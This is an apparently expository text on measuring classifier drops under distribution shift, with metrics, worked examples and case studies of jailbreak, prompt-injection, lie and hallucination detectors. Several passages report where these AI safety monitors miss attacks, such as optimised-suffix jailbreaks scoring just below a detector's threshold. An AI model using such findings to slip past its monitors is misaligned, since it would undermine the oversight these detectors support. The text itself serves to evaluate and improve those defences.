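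Even with correct labels, a constructed shift may not predict how a classifier's performance changes on real data. Stammel and colleagues tested this with medical images. They trained a generative model on X-rays labelled with scanner make and the patient's recorded sex. To create a counterfactual image, the model encodes an X-ray as hidden variables, replaces the scanner label and decodes the image from the same variables. The result approximates how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on the other scanner. They compared the change in each classifier's performance on these images with its change on matched real images from the other scanner. They made the same comparison for simple alterations such as blur, contrast and sharpness.

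Across 18 chest X-ray classifiers, performance changes on counterfactual images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. The counterfactual images also predicted the direction of change correctly in every case, including an improvement on one scanner. For changes of recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85, compared with about 0.47 for the best simple alterations. In mammography, with three unfamiliar scanners, the correlation was 0.69 and the predicted direction was correct 96% of the time, but the counterfactual images underestimated the drop in performance, especially for one older machine.

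The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the method ranks individual classifiers. It pools a shift that hurt performance with one that helped, and that contrast alone can produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which depends only on whether pairs of results fall in the same order, was 0.49 (0.13 for the best simple alteration). The classifiers also shared architectures and test images, so the 18 results were not independent. The generative model had trained on unlabelled images from the target scanners, so the method can remove the need to label a new cohort, but it can't predict performance on a scanner from which nobody has collected images.

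## How is a drop in performance measured and compared?

A score on a shifted test set means little until a tester compares it with another score. Let S(A→B) be the score of a model trained on data A and tested on data B, with P for the training distribution and Q for the shifted data. The usual comparison is with the same model's in-distribution score:

training-side drop = S(P→P) − S(P→Q)

This is the loss that a developer sees when moving a classifier to new data. It can arise because the new examples are unfamiliar to this classifier or because they are harder for any classifier. The other comparison is with a model trained on the shifted data:

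target-side drop = S(Q→Q) − S(P→Q)

The target-side drop estimates what the classifier loses by having trained on P instead of Q. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

training-side drop = target-side drop + [S(P→P) − S(Q→Q)]

The term in brackets is the difficulty gap, the amount by which Q is harder than P for models trained on their own data.

Calderon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, a training-side drop of 15 points each time. If models trained on those two domains score 80 and 70 on their own domains, the target-side drops are 5 and −5. In the second case, the transferred model does better than the one trained on that domain. Conversely, a model that scores 70 on the hard domain it was trained on and 80 on an easy one appears to have improved, but if a model trained on the easy domain scores 90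 there, the target-side drop is 10 points.

To see how often this matters, they measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks, from sentiment analysis to summarisation. Every domain within a task had the same amount of labelled data, so each could serve for both training and testing. For fine-tuned models, the difficulty gap explained at least 75% of the variation in training-side drops in five of the seven tasks, and between 2% and 60% of the variation in target-side drops across all seven. They conclude that a large training-side drop often reflects a harder target.

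Part of that result is arithmetic, because the difficulty gap is one of the two terms in the training-side drop. The result was also weakest in the two tasks with the largest average drops, both forms of sentiment analysis, where the gap explained only 27% and 34% of the variation. A large training-side drop is therefore a reason to measure the target-side drop rather than assume that the target is hard.

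### A worked example

Suppose the office assistant's classifier has an F1 of 0.92 on its in-distribution test. The developer then tests it on three shifted sets and trains a separate model for each set. The figures in this example are invented.

| Shift | Transferred model | Model trained on the target | Training-side drop | Target-side drop | Difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
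| Schema | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.21 | **0.19** | 0.02 |
| Source | 0.66 | 0.74 | **0.26** | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Source shift has the largest training-side drop, but most of it remains even for a model trained on the new source. The new agent's mistakes may be subtle, or the new annotators may disagree so often that no classifier could score much higher. Schema shift has the largest target-side drop. The calls are about as easy to judge as before, but the classifier fails because it learned from the old tools. A developer who can label only one new dataset would therefore gain most by labelling calls in the new schema, although the training-side drops alone would suggest labelling data from the new source.

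The accuracy of the target-side drop depends on the model trained on the target. If the developer has 10,000 bank records but only 500 in the new schema, that model will score too low and the drop will look too small. Duplicates or shortcuts in the new data can inflate that model's score and make the drop look too large. Both models need similar amounts of data, the same tuning effort and a clean split between training and test data.

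### Prevalence

Changes in prevalence affect F1 as well as precision. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − π)/π)

which is a rearrangement of a formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024). Take a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 2,000 tool calls. If 1,000 of the calls are wrong, the classifier flags 800 of them, along with 50 correct calls, and F1 is 0.86. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 80 of them and 95 correct calls, and F1 is 0.58. The fall of 0.28 is larger than any drop in the worked example.

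*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that prevalence can also change which classifier looks better. Consider a second classifier that predicts positives less often, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Its F1 is lower than the first classifier's at 50% prevalence (0.75 against 0.86) but higher at 5% (0.67 against 0.58).

Testers can avoid the problem by using a measure that does not depend on prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of recall and the share of negatives that the classifier does not flag, which is 0.875 for the first classifier at either prevalence. Macro-F1 does not solve the problem, because the F1 score of each class still depends on prevalence. Testers can also keep F1 but reweight the examples so that all classes are equally common in every test set, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation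 Metrics* (2024) calls prevalence calibration. Both remedies help with comparing test sets but can mislead about deployment. At 5% prevalence, more than half of the first classifier's flags are false alarms, which cannot be seen from its balanced accuracy of 0.875.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied such corrections to the results of a linear word-frequency classifier trained on a popular collection of genuine and fake news articles. On topics absent from training, F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%. Verma restored the original proportions by keeping all the fake articles in the new test set and drawing random samples of the genuine ones. Averaged over these samples, F1 was 0.943, so the change in prevalence accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

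Verma also left the test set unchanged and searched for the threshold with the highest F1, which was 0.889 and recovered about 45% of the drop. The effects of the two corrections can't be added because they overlap, since a stricter threshold helps when genuine articles are more common.

Average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and needs no threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma attributes this to a real loss of discrimination. But average precision also depends on prevalence, so some of the fall could have occurred with the ranking unchanged. The 4.8-point drop in F1 that remained after matching is better evidence of a real loss, although part of it may come from a badly placed threshold. The conclusion is clearer for DistilBERT, a fine-tuned neural network, whose F1 was 0.999 on the original topics and 0.689 on the new ones after matching, so prevalence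 can't be the main cause.

### Threshold failure and ranking failure

A classifier with a fixed threshold can fail on new data in two ways. In a ranking failure, it no longer scores positive examples above negative ones, and no choice of threshold can restore its performance. In a threshold failure, it still ranks examples correctly, but their scores have shifted relative to the threshold. For example, if every score rises by 0.2, AUROC stays the same because the order is unchanged, but many negatives that were correctly classified may now be above the threshold.

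Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that error rates at a fixed threshold can change sharply while AUROC barely changes. They kept a probe, its threshold and the test prompts fixed, and changed only the underlying language model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another case, recall fell from 74% to 37% with an equally small change in AUROC. To repair this, Shire and Kim set a new threshold using ordinary prompts stored from before the update, which required no new labels. In the nine cases where they tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 4% of its target. The same repair would apply if the data changed instead of the model.

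New data can cause the same failure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that when medical statements changed from textbook language to other styles, the ranking held but the scale of the scores changed.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. The threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but chance would explain a rate of only up to about 9%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the false-positive rate back under control, but with Llama-3 it reduced MTK's average recall over twelve families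 of jailbreaks from 93% to 74%.

For one of those families, which appends an optimised string to a harmful request, the detectors failed in both ways. With Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for this family but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them when the threshold was lowered to give a false-positive rate of 7.6%, so most of the attacks had scored just below the original threshold. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.09 for the same family with Llama-3, so it almost always scored these attacks below harmless prompts.

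Many cases fall between these extremes. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) took guard models whose thresholds had been set on chat prompts and reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions. This closed most of the gap for one group of harmful instructions, where AUROC was 0.98–1.00. For another group, where AUROC was 0.74–0.96, the guards could catch the harmful instructions only by raising many more false alarms. The new thresholds were also imprecise, because each depended on the one or two harmless instructions with the highest scores.

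To tell the two failures apart, a tester can report three things for each shifted set: AUROC; recall and false-positive rate at the original threshold; and recall after resetting the threshold to match the original false-positive rate. The tester should reset the threshold on different examples from those used for the final score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses the same set for both and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

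### What AUROC can hide

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, so it averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A classifier that screens mostly harmless traffic may be usable only at false-positive rates below 1%, which make up a hundredth of that range. It could catch nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones, and its AUROC would still be 0.99.

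The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which detects attacks in prompts, compares the detector's first and second versions on a private benchmark of data distinct from the training data. AUROC was only about 0.01 higher for the second version (0.998, against 0.987), but recall, the share of attacks caught, was 76 percentage points higher at a 1% false-positive rate (97.5%, against 21.2%).

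The order of two detectors can even reverse depending on the metric. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a language model processes. Meta's first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught fewer of the injections (12.8% against 20.4%). A shift can also barely change AUROC while removing most of the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is where some detectors of AI-written text lose the most performance.

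### Averages over groups

When a test has several held-out groups, a tester can compute a metric on all the examples pooled together, or compute it for each group and average the results. The two methods can give very different AUROCs. Suppose a classifier scores correct calls 0.1 and wrong calls 0.3 at the bank, but scores correct calls 0.5 and wrong calls 0.7 at the travel agency. The ranking within each firm is perfect, so the average AUROC is 1. If all four categories have equal numbers of calls, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because wrong calls at the bank score below correct calls at the travel agency. The pooled figure is relevant if both firms must share a threshold, and the average if each can have its own.

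Pooling can also overstate the performance of a classifier that uses the group as a shortcut, because its pooled AUROC may be high even if its AUROC within each group is near 0.5. But averaging the within-group AUROCs is not always possible, because AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, such as eleven of the seventeen in Fomin's study.

An average over groups can hide a group on which the classifier is useless. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK with Llama-3 had an average recall of 74%, but its recall was 96% on one family of jailbreaks and 0.2% on another. Calderon and colleagues therefore report the worst drop as well as the average. For a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the average drop in sentiment analysis was 3 points, but the worst training-side drop was 14 and the worst target-side drop was 20. The average training-side and target-side drops are identical when every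 domain is used equally for training and testing, because the differences in difficulty cancel out. The two measures differ only for particular shifts, or when a tester has selected hard targets.

### Depth F1

A group's score is an average over its examples, some of which may closely resemble the training data. If a classifier was trained on requests to a bank, a travel agency's request to move a meeting resembles the training data, but a request to rebook a missed connection does not. *Depth F1* (Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum, 2024) proposes a score that gives more weight to examples unlike the training data.

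They first convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The depth of a test example t is

D(t) = 2 − (average cosine distance from t to the training examples)

so a high depth means that t resembles the training data. In one of their tests, with phone reviews for training and baby-product reviews for testing, a review praising some "protectors" had a depth of 1.23, since it could almost have described a phone case. A review of a bowl that does not fit small high chairs had a depth of 0.94. Each test example then receives the weight

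w(t) = [D(s₀) − D(t)] / Σ [D(s₀) − D(t′)]

where s₀ is the training example with the greatest depth and the sum runs over all test examples t′. Depth F1 is the ordinary formula with weights in place of counts:

DF1 = 2·DTP / (2·DTP + DFP + DFN)

where DTP, DFP and DFN are the total weights of the true positives, false positives and false negatives. A cut-off, λ, makes the test stricter by removing the λ% of test examples that most resemble the training data.

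Seegmiller and colleagues demonstrate the measure on two simulated classifiers. Classifier A is equally likely to be right on any example, while classifier B becomes less accurate as examples become less familiar. A's ordinary F1 score is 0.822 and B's is 0.833, so B looks slightly better. Depth F1 is 0.829 for A and 0.809 for B, and B's score falls to 0.744 when the more familiar half of the examples is removed. They find the same pattern in some real classifiers, both fine-tuned and prompted.

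Unfamiliar examples are not always harder, however. In one test on film reviews, a classifier improved slightly when only the least familiar 10% remained, apparently because those reviews were easier to judge. With 1,000 test examples, that 10% is also only 100 reviews. The result depends on the embedding model too. A model that represents general meaning might place `send_email` and `dispatch_message` close together, so Depth F1 would give little weight to a change that confuses the classifier. Like F1, Depth F1 also depends on prevalence. If positives are rarer among unfamiliar examples, the score can fall as λ rises even when recall and the false-positive rate stay constant.

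### How certain is a drop?

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can change its score. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK, which judges prompts by comparing them with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, with about 50 seeds. With the language model Mistral, its recall for one family of jailbreaks ranged from 0 to 100%, while its average AUROC changed relatively little. The range was just as wide when they redrew only the reference bank. The seeds in MTK's released code ranked first for average AUROC on three of the four language models and second on the other, so those runs alone would have given too favourable a picture.

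Random seeds affect the two drops differently. The training-side drop compares one trained model on two test sets, while the target-side drop compares two separately trained models and so includes random variation from both training runs. Testing both models on the same examples removes some of the sampling error. For either drop, a tester should repeat the training several times and report the spread of the drop, because it can't be calculated from the spreads of the two scores alone.

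More test examples reduce sampling error within a group, but they provide no information about groups outside the test. Suppose a tester wants to know a classifier's average accuracy on new domains and has K held-out domains with n examples each. If true accuracy varies between domains with standard deviation τ, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result within a domain, the standard error of the average is roughly

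√[(τ² + σ²/n) / K]

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. If average accuracy is 80% and τ is 10 points (invented figures), a 95% interval from four domains is about ±16 points with either 500 or 5,000 examples per domain. Spreading 2,000 examples over sixteen domains instead of four narrows the interval to about ±6 points. In a leave-one-group-out test, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the models share most of their training data and their errors are not independent.

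Many published intervals leave out this variation between groups. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws repeated random samples from the test results and records how much the score varies. If it draws individual examples, the interval applies only to the groups in the test, a limitation that Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge for unseen kinds of jailbreak. Drawing whole groups makes the interval reflect the variation between them. Shire and Kim had 156 measurements of how changes in AUROC relate to changes in the false-positive rate, but from only nine combinations of model update and dataset. The correlation was 0.37, and when they resampled whole combinations, the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.67. Resampling groups is not possible with a single held-out source, because one group provides no estimate of τ.

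## What happens when only the subject matter changes?

When the office assistant's classifier moves from the bank to the travel agency, its accuracy can fall even if the tools, the labelling rule, the agent model and the annotators all stay the same. The new subject brings unfamiliar words and breaks shortcuts that depended on the old topics. The frequency and form of errors can also change.

### Why a new subject can cause mistakes

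Vocabulary is the most visible difference. "Layover" and "half board" never occur in the bank's records. A classifier that only counts words has no weights for words that weren't in its training data, but one built on a pretrained language model usually has some representation of their meaning.

Testers can measure how much the wording of test prompts differs from that of training prompts. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* for LEG, a small classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. Ignoring common function words, 43% of the test prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset had a similarity below 0.1 with even the closest training prompt in another dataset, AEGIS2.0. The largest LEG model had an F1 of 0.79 on the WildGuardMix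 test set when trained on AEGIS2.0, and 0.88 when trained on WildGuardMix itself. Unfamiliar wording therefore does not always make a classifier fail, although this comparison changes the dataset as well as the words.

Topic words can also act as shortcuts. If most of the bank's wrong calls happened to involve mortgages, "mortgage" would predict errors at the bank but not at the travel agency. The fake-news collection that Verma audited is an extreme case. Its genuine and fake articles have no topic labels in common, so a classifier given only the label had an F1 of 1. A classifier trained on the text alone still had an F1 of 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, because differences in editorial style appear throughout the text. The topic labels also partly correspond to publishers, so Verma's test on new topics is not a pure domain shift.

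Training data can weaken such shortcuts by including the same topic in both classes. For every category of harm, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones and change only the intent or framing. Some LEG results suggest that this kind of data helps. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The largest LEG model wrongly flagged 22% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on AEGIS2.0 and 1.6% after training on WildGuardMix, which contains many harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. But *WildGuard* (2024) modelled some of those prompts on XSTest's categories, so XSTest was a less demanding test for the model trained on WildGuardMix.

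Error rates can differ greatly between subjects. *HalluScan* (2026) tested four small language models, which gave wrong answers to 93% of a set of questions about common misconceptions but only 2.5% of a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Detection thresholds chosen on the first set had an average F1 of 0.85 on that set and 0.06 on the second. These scores reveal little about detection, because flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the first set and 0.05 on the second. The second set had only five wrong answers out of 200, and the question format also changed, so the experiment illustrates how base rates affect F1 better than it measures how large the effect usually is.

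Finally, the evidence for the label may differ between domains. At the bank, a classifier might find most errors by checking whether the amount in the call matches the amount in the request. That kind of check could miss an error at the travel agency, where every argument could match the request and the call could still be wrong because two flights overlap. False statements by language models also vary by domain. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, cite benchmarks in which medical errors include invented trial results, while financial errors are often plausible but incorrect numbers.

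Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers to predict a language model's mistakes from the activity of its individual neurons. Across five models, AUROC averaged 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in the other five. They conclude that the neurons involved differ by subject. However, each domain was a separate dataset with its own task, such as answering trivia questions, judging the sentiment of financial news or finding vulnerabilities in code.

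*Rift* (2026) kept the task the same. A probe trained to detect a model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. There were only 12 facts per subject, and a test on which every score is perfect may be too easy to reveal a modest drop. Lies and honest mistakes may also differ inside a model. Even so, the contrast is a reason to suspect that a change of task caused part of the drop that Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to subject matter.

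### Unsafe prompts on topics left out of training

A test of LEG by Islam and Surdeanu comes closer to changing only the subject matter. WildGuardMix sorts its unsafe prompts by type of risk. Islam and Surdeanu chose four types at random, removed all examples of them from the training data, and trained an 86-million-parameter version of LEG on the rest. They compared it with the same model trained on the full dataset. The input format and the definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" stayed the same, and the held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

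| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic left out | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 0.873 | **0.622** | 24 → **14** of 31 |
| Misinformation | 0.989 | 0.989 | 43 → 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 | 49 → 48 of 60 |
| Violence | 0.987 | 1.000 | 39 → 40 of 40 |

The last column is a reconstruction. *WildGuard* gives the number of test prompts for each topic and lists harmless prompts as a separate category, so the test set for each topic probably contains only unsafe prompts. If so, precision is 1 and F1 = 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. Under this formula, all eight F1 scores correspond to whole numbers of flagged prompts.

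If the reconstruction is right, the test does not measure false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 1 on all four topics. PIDS-Bench avoids this problem by including harmless prompts in every domain. The samples are also small, so even catching 40 out of 40 violent prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

Both models were tested on the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between topics can't explain the drop in performance on copyright. The smaller training set can't explain much of it either, because performance on the other three topics barely fell.

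A more likely reason is that the remaining training data still covered topics similar to those three, including cyberattacks, encouragement of unsafe acts and misinformation that causes material harm. None of the remaining topics is obviously similar to copyright, and a request to reproduce a novel in full may contain no alarming words.

Harmless prompts about copyright may have worsened LEG's result on that topic. WildGuardMix includes, for example, a question about writing a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class. If Islam and Surdeanu removed only the unsafe prompts on each topic, copyright appeared in the reduced dataset only in prompts labelled safe, and LEG could have learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of safety. They did not test either explanation. They conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the words of each topic,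 which fits the results for misinformation, fraud and violence but not the result for copyright.

### Faulty agents in a physical environment

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tested how well a fault detector transfers between kinds of agent task. A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on a task, with a thought, an action and an observation at each step. TrajAD, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, reads a trajectory, decides whether it is faulty and, if so, identifies the first faulty step.

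Its 63,484 trajectories cover reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical environment, usually simulated. To create a faulty trajectory, Liu and colleagues altered one step of a correct one and had a language model write the rest. The fault could make the task fail, add redundant steps, or make the agent continue when it should have stopped. They used the same procedure and three kinds of fault in every domain. They paired each faulty trajectory with its correct original, so half of the examples were faulty.

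They then trained a model on four domains and tested it on the fifth, embodied tasks:

| Model | Detection (macro-F1) | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| Trained without embodied tasks | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

The model trained on the other domains achieved 94% of the improvement from full training on detection and 65% on locating the fault. One possible reason is that a trajectory can contain many signs that something has gone wrong, whereas finding the first mistake requires knowing what each action should have done.

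The scoring rule may also contribute to the 14-point gap. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and described the fault in words that overlapped sufficiently with a reference description. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without recognising the fault. Some of the gap may therefore come from trouble describing unfamiliar actions rather than trouble locating the faulty step.

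The detection result has a different weakness. A language model wrote the end of every faulty trajectory, while the normal ones came from an existing collection. If the two differ in style, a classifier could rely on that difference instead of the fault itself, and this would work equally well in the held-out domain. Trajectories from agents that failed on their own would not have this difference, so testing on them would show how much the result depends on it.

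Embodied tasks also have their own set of actions, so domain and input schema change together, as in the SAFETY SENTRY test. Either change could explain the loss in location. Liu and colleagues held out only one of the five domains, so it is unclear whether holding out mathematics or programming would give a similar result.

### From general to biomedical questions

Some probes are trained to detect a language model's false answers. The activations that they use depend on the subject of the question as well as on whether the answer is correct, so a probe may learn features that work only for familiar subjects. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the part that depends on the question. At each layer of the language model, they take one vector at the end of the question, h_Q, and another at the end of the answer, h_A, and calculate

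v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

The subtraction removes the part of the answer vector that points along the question vector, h_Q, so the remainder, v, is at right angles to h_Q. The method then selects the layers and neurons that best separate correct answers from wrong ones in the training data, and a small neural network classifies the answer from their values.

Yao and colleagues trained detectors on three sets of general questions (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For comparison, they also trained detectors on BioASQ's own training data. SAPLMA, the strongest existing probe in most of their tests, uses only the answer vector. The table gives AUROC on BioASQ:

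| Language model | SAPLMA, biomedical training | SAPLMA, general training | v, biomedical training | v, general training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

The target-side drop was 0.17–0.26 for SAPLMA and about 0.02 for v. A third detector, which used v together with the question vector, scored highest after biomedical training (0.81–0.86), but its drop was 0.10–0.18. Information about the question thus improved detection on familiar subjects but made it transfer less well, as a shortcut would.

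These figures come from one random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Yao and colleagues repeated the transfer test with five seeds for the two Qwen models. On Qwen3-30B, SAPLMA's average rose to 0.724, which reduced v's lead from 0.14 to 0.04. On Qwen3-14B, v's average lead was 0.26, slightly more than with the single seed.

The subtraction also explains only part of the lead. An answer-only detector with the same selection of layers and neurons but no subtraction reached 0.66 on Qwen3-14B, about halfway between SAPLMA and v. A question-only detector reached 0.71 on the same model, so some of what transfers may be information about which questions the model tends to get wrong.

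Within each comparison, the language model answering the questions and the task of classifying its answers stayed the same. But the dataset changed along with the subject, so the questions also had different authors and possibly a different style. The labelling method also varied. A language model judged the answers to BioASQ and two of the training sets, while the SQuAD labels depended on how many words an answer shared with the reference. The large drop for SAPLMA therefore can't be attributed to biomedicine alone. Separating subject from source would require holding out the medical questions within a general dataset such as TriviaQA.

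### How far a small drop generalises

A small domain drop justifies expecting similar performance on the tested topics if the format and labelling rule stay the same. Expecting it on other topics requires evidence that they resemble the tested ones. If Islam and Surdeanu's random draw had missed copyright, LEG might have appeared to handle any new topic. Some tests of AI-text detectors hold out every topic in turn, which makes such an exception harder to miss. The held-out topics should also vary in how closely they resemble the rest of the training data, because a topic similar to one in training is an easy test.

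## What happens when the tools, fields or tables change?

If the bank replaces `send_email` with `dispatch_message`, its staff still make the same requests and the assistant can make the same mistakes. But the classifier may fail, because it may have learned to judge a call by the tool's name or by the names or order of its fields. A developer can respond by translating the new schema into the old one, adding tool definitions to the input or varying the names during training. These remedies would not teach the classifier what it may need to know about a new subject, such as air travel.

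### How a classifier comes to depend on names and positions

The simplest way to represent tools is to reserve one input for each tool in the training data and set it to 1 when the agent calls that tool. The classifier then learns a weight for each tool. If most wrong calls at the bank involved `update_event`, that tool would get a high weight, which would apply even to correct calls. A new tool has no input, so the classifier has no learned weight for it.

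In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) used inputs of this kind, along with the length of each tool's response and a numerical code for the arguments, to detect attacks on agents. AUROC was 0.898 on a random split but 0.640 when the training and test sets had no tasks in common. Zavrak attributes the drop to the detector having learned which tools accompanied which tasks. AUROC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891, for detectors that read the text of the arguments and responses.

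A fine-tuned language model reads tool names as text, so it can still read a name it hasn't seen before. But it can learn to associate particular names with particular verdicts, and it can also depend on where they appear in the input. In *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) trained a small text model to distinguish real from synthetic rows in a single table of consumer data. Its AUROC on unseen rows was 0.64. Shuffling the columns, without changing any name or value, reduced this to 0.52. When the columns were also shuffled during training, the model reached only 0.54 on shuffled rows and 0.51 on rows in the original order.

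### Verifiers of database queries

Every database has its own tables and columns, so a classifier that judges queries faces a new input schema whenever it moves to another database. A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a verifier estimates whether the query is correct. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) studied queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 800 questions about eight databases from the BIRD benchmark. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a human-written one. The model's most frequent query for each question was correct 45% of the time.

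Richardson trained four verifiers on 6,400 labelled queries. One was a feature classifier, which used embeddings, the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to its own query, and the agreement between eight attempts at the same question. The other three were fine-tuned language models that read the question, the schema, the query and a hint about the data supplied by BIRD. To test transfer, Richardson held out each database in turn. The table gives AUROC:

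| Verifier | In-distribution | Unseen databases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature classifier | 0.768 | 0.661 | 0.107 |
| ModernBERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.670 | 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.766 | 0.659 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.798 | 0.662 | 0.136 |

Moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter judge to the 7-billion-parameter one increased AUROC by 0.032 in-distribution but by only 0.003 on unseen databases. Richardson takes this as a sign that the verifiers rely on surface regularities of particular schemas. Making the training data more varied by adding 20 databases from another benchmark, Spider, increased AUROC on unseen databases slightly, from 0.659 to 0.682. Training a verifier on a stronger model's written reasons as well as its verdicts made transfer worse (0.564, against 0.653 with verdicts alone).

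The averaging method may account for part of the drop. The scores on unseen databases are averages of each database's AUROC. GPT-4o, which Richardson prompted without training, scored 0.710 by this method but 0.770 with all questions pooled. If the in-distribution scores are pooled, a difference of the same size would explain more than half of the feature classifier's drop. The effect could be larger for a trained verifier, which can learn which databases GPT-4o-mini makes the most mistakes on and use the database as a shortcut.

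The in-distribution scores may also be too high because of how the examples were split. The 6,400 training examples match the number of attempts, eight for each of 800 questions. If the in-distribution split put attempts at the same question in both the training and test sets, the verifiers would have had an advantage that disappears when a whole database is held out.

A verifier can also score low on new databases when it has no direct access to column names. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on 2,000 queries from 69 BIRD databases. Its 67 inputs describe a query in general terms, such as whether the question is ambiguous, whether the schema supports the joins and whether the query sorts its results. The final classifier never received a table or column name, although the language models that produced many of its inputs did. On held-out databases its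 AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.583 for GradeSQL-7B, a fine-tuned language model. A score in this range is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has memorised names, unless the tester also knows its score on familiar databases.

### Synthetic rows in unfamiliar tables

Detectors of synthetic tables are meant to identify fabricated rows in data such as medical or financial records. Kindji and colleagues tested detectors using 14 public tables with 7 to 51 columns. Half of the rows in each table were real, and four programs each generated a quarter of the rest. They trained the detectors on some of the tables and had them classify individual rows from others.

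An ordinary table classifier expects a fixed number of columns, each with a fixed meaning, so it can't accept rows from most other tables. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (Kindji, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) tested an encoding that places the numerical columns first and the categorical ones after them, with padding to fill gaps. The third input could then be a person's age in one table and the size of a house in another. With this encoding, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) had an AUROC of 0.77 on tables that appeared in training and 0.51 on unseen tables. A transformer that read each row as continuous text did slightly worse on familiar tables (0.73) but better on unseen ones (0.60).

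The newer method keeps the text but removes the order of the columns:

1. It writes each cell as a column name and a value, such as `age:41`.
2. A small transformer reads each of these strings separately, one character at a time, and converts it into a list of 192 numbers.
3. A second transformer combines these lists without any information about their order and classifies the row as real or synthetic.

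A row can have any number of columns, and rearranging them does not change the result. The characters inside each string keep their order, because otherwise a column called `elbow` would look the same as one called `below`.

On unseen tables, this method had an AUROC of 0.67. Adding table adaptation raised this to 0.69, but scores varied by 0.04–0.05 between the three rounds of testing, so the gain is uncertain. Table adaptation adds a second output that predicts which table a row came from, then adjusts the model's internal representation to make that prediction harder. It worked only partly, as a separate classifier could still identify the table from the representation 89% of the time, down from 99% before adaptation.

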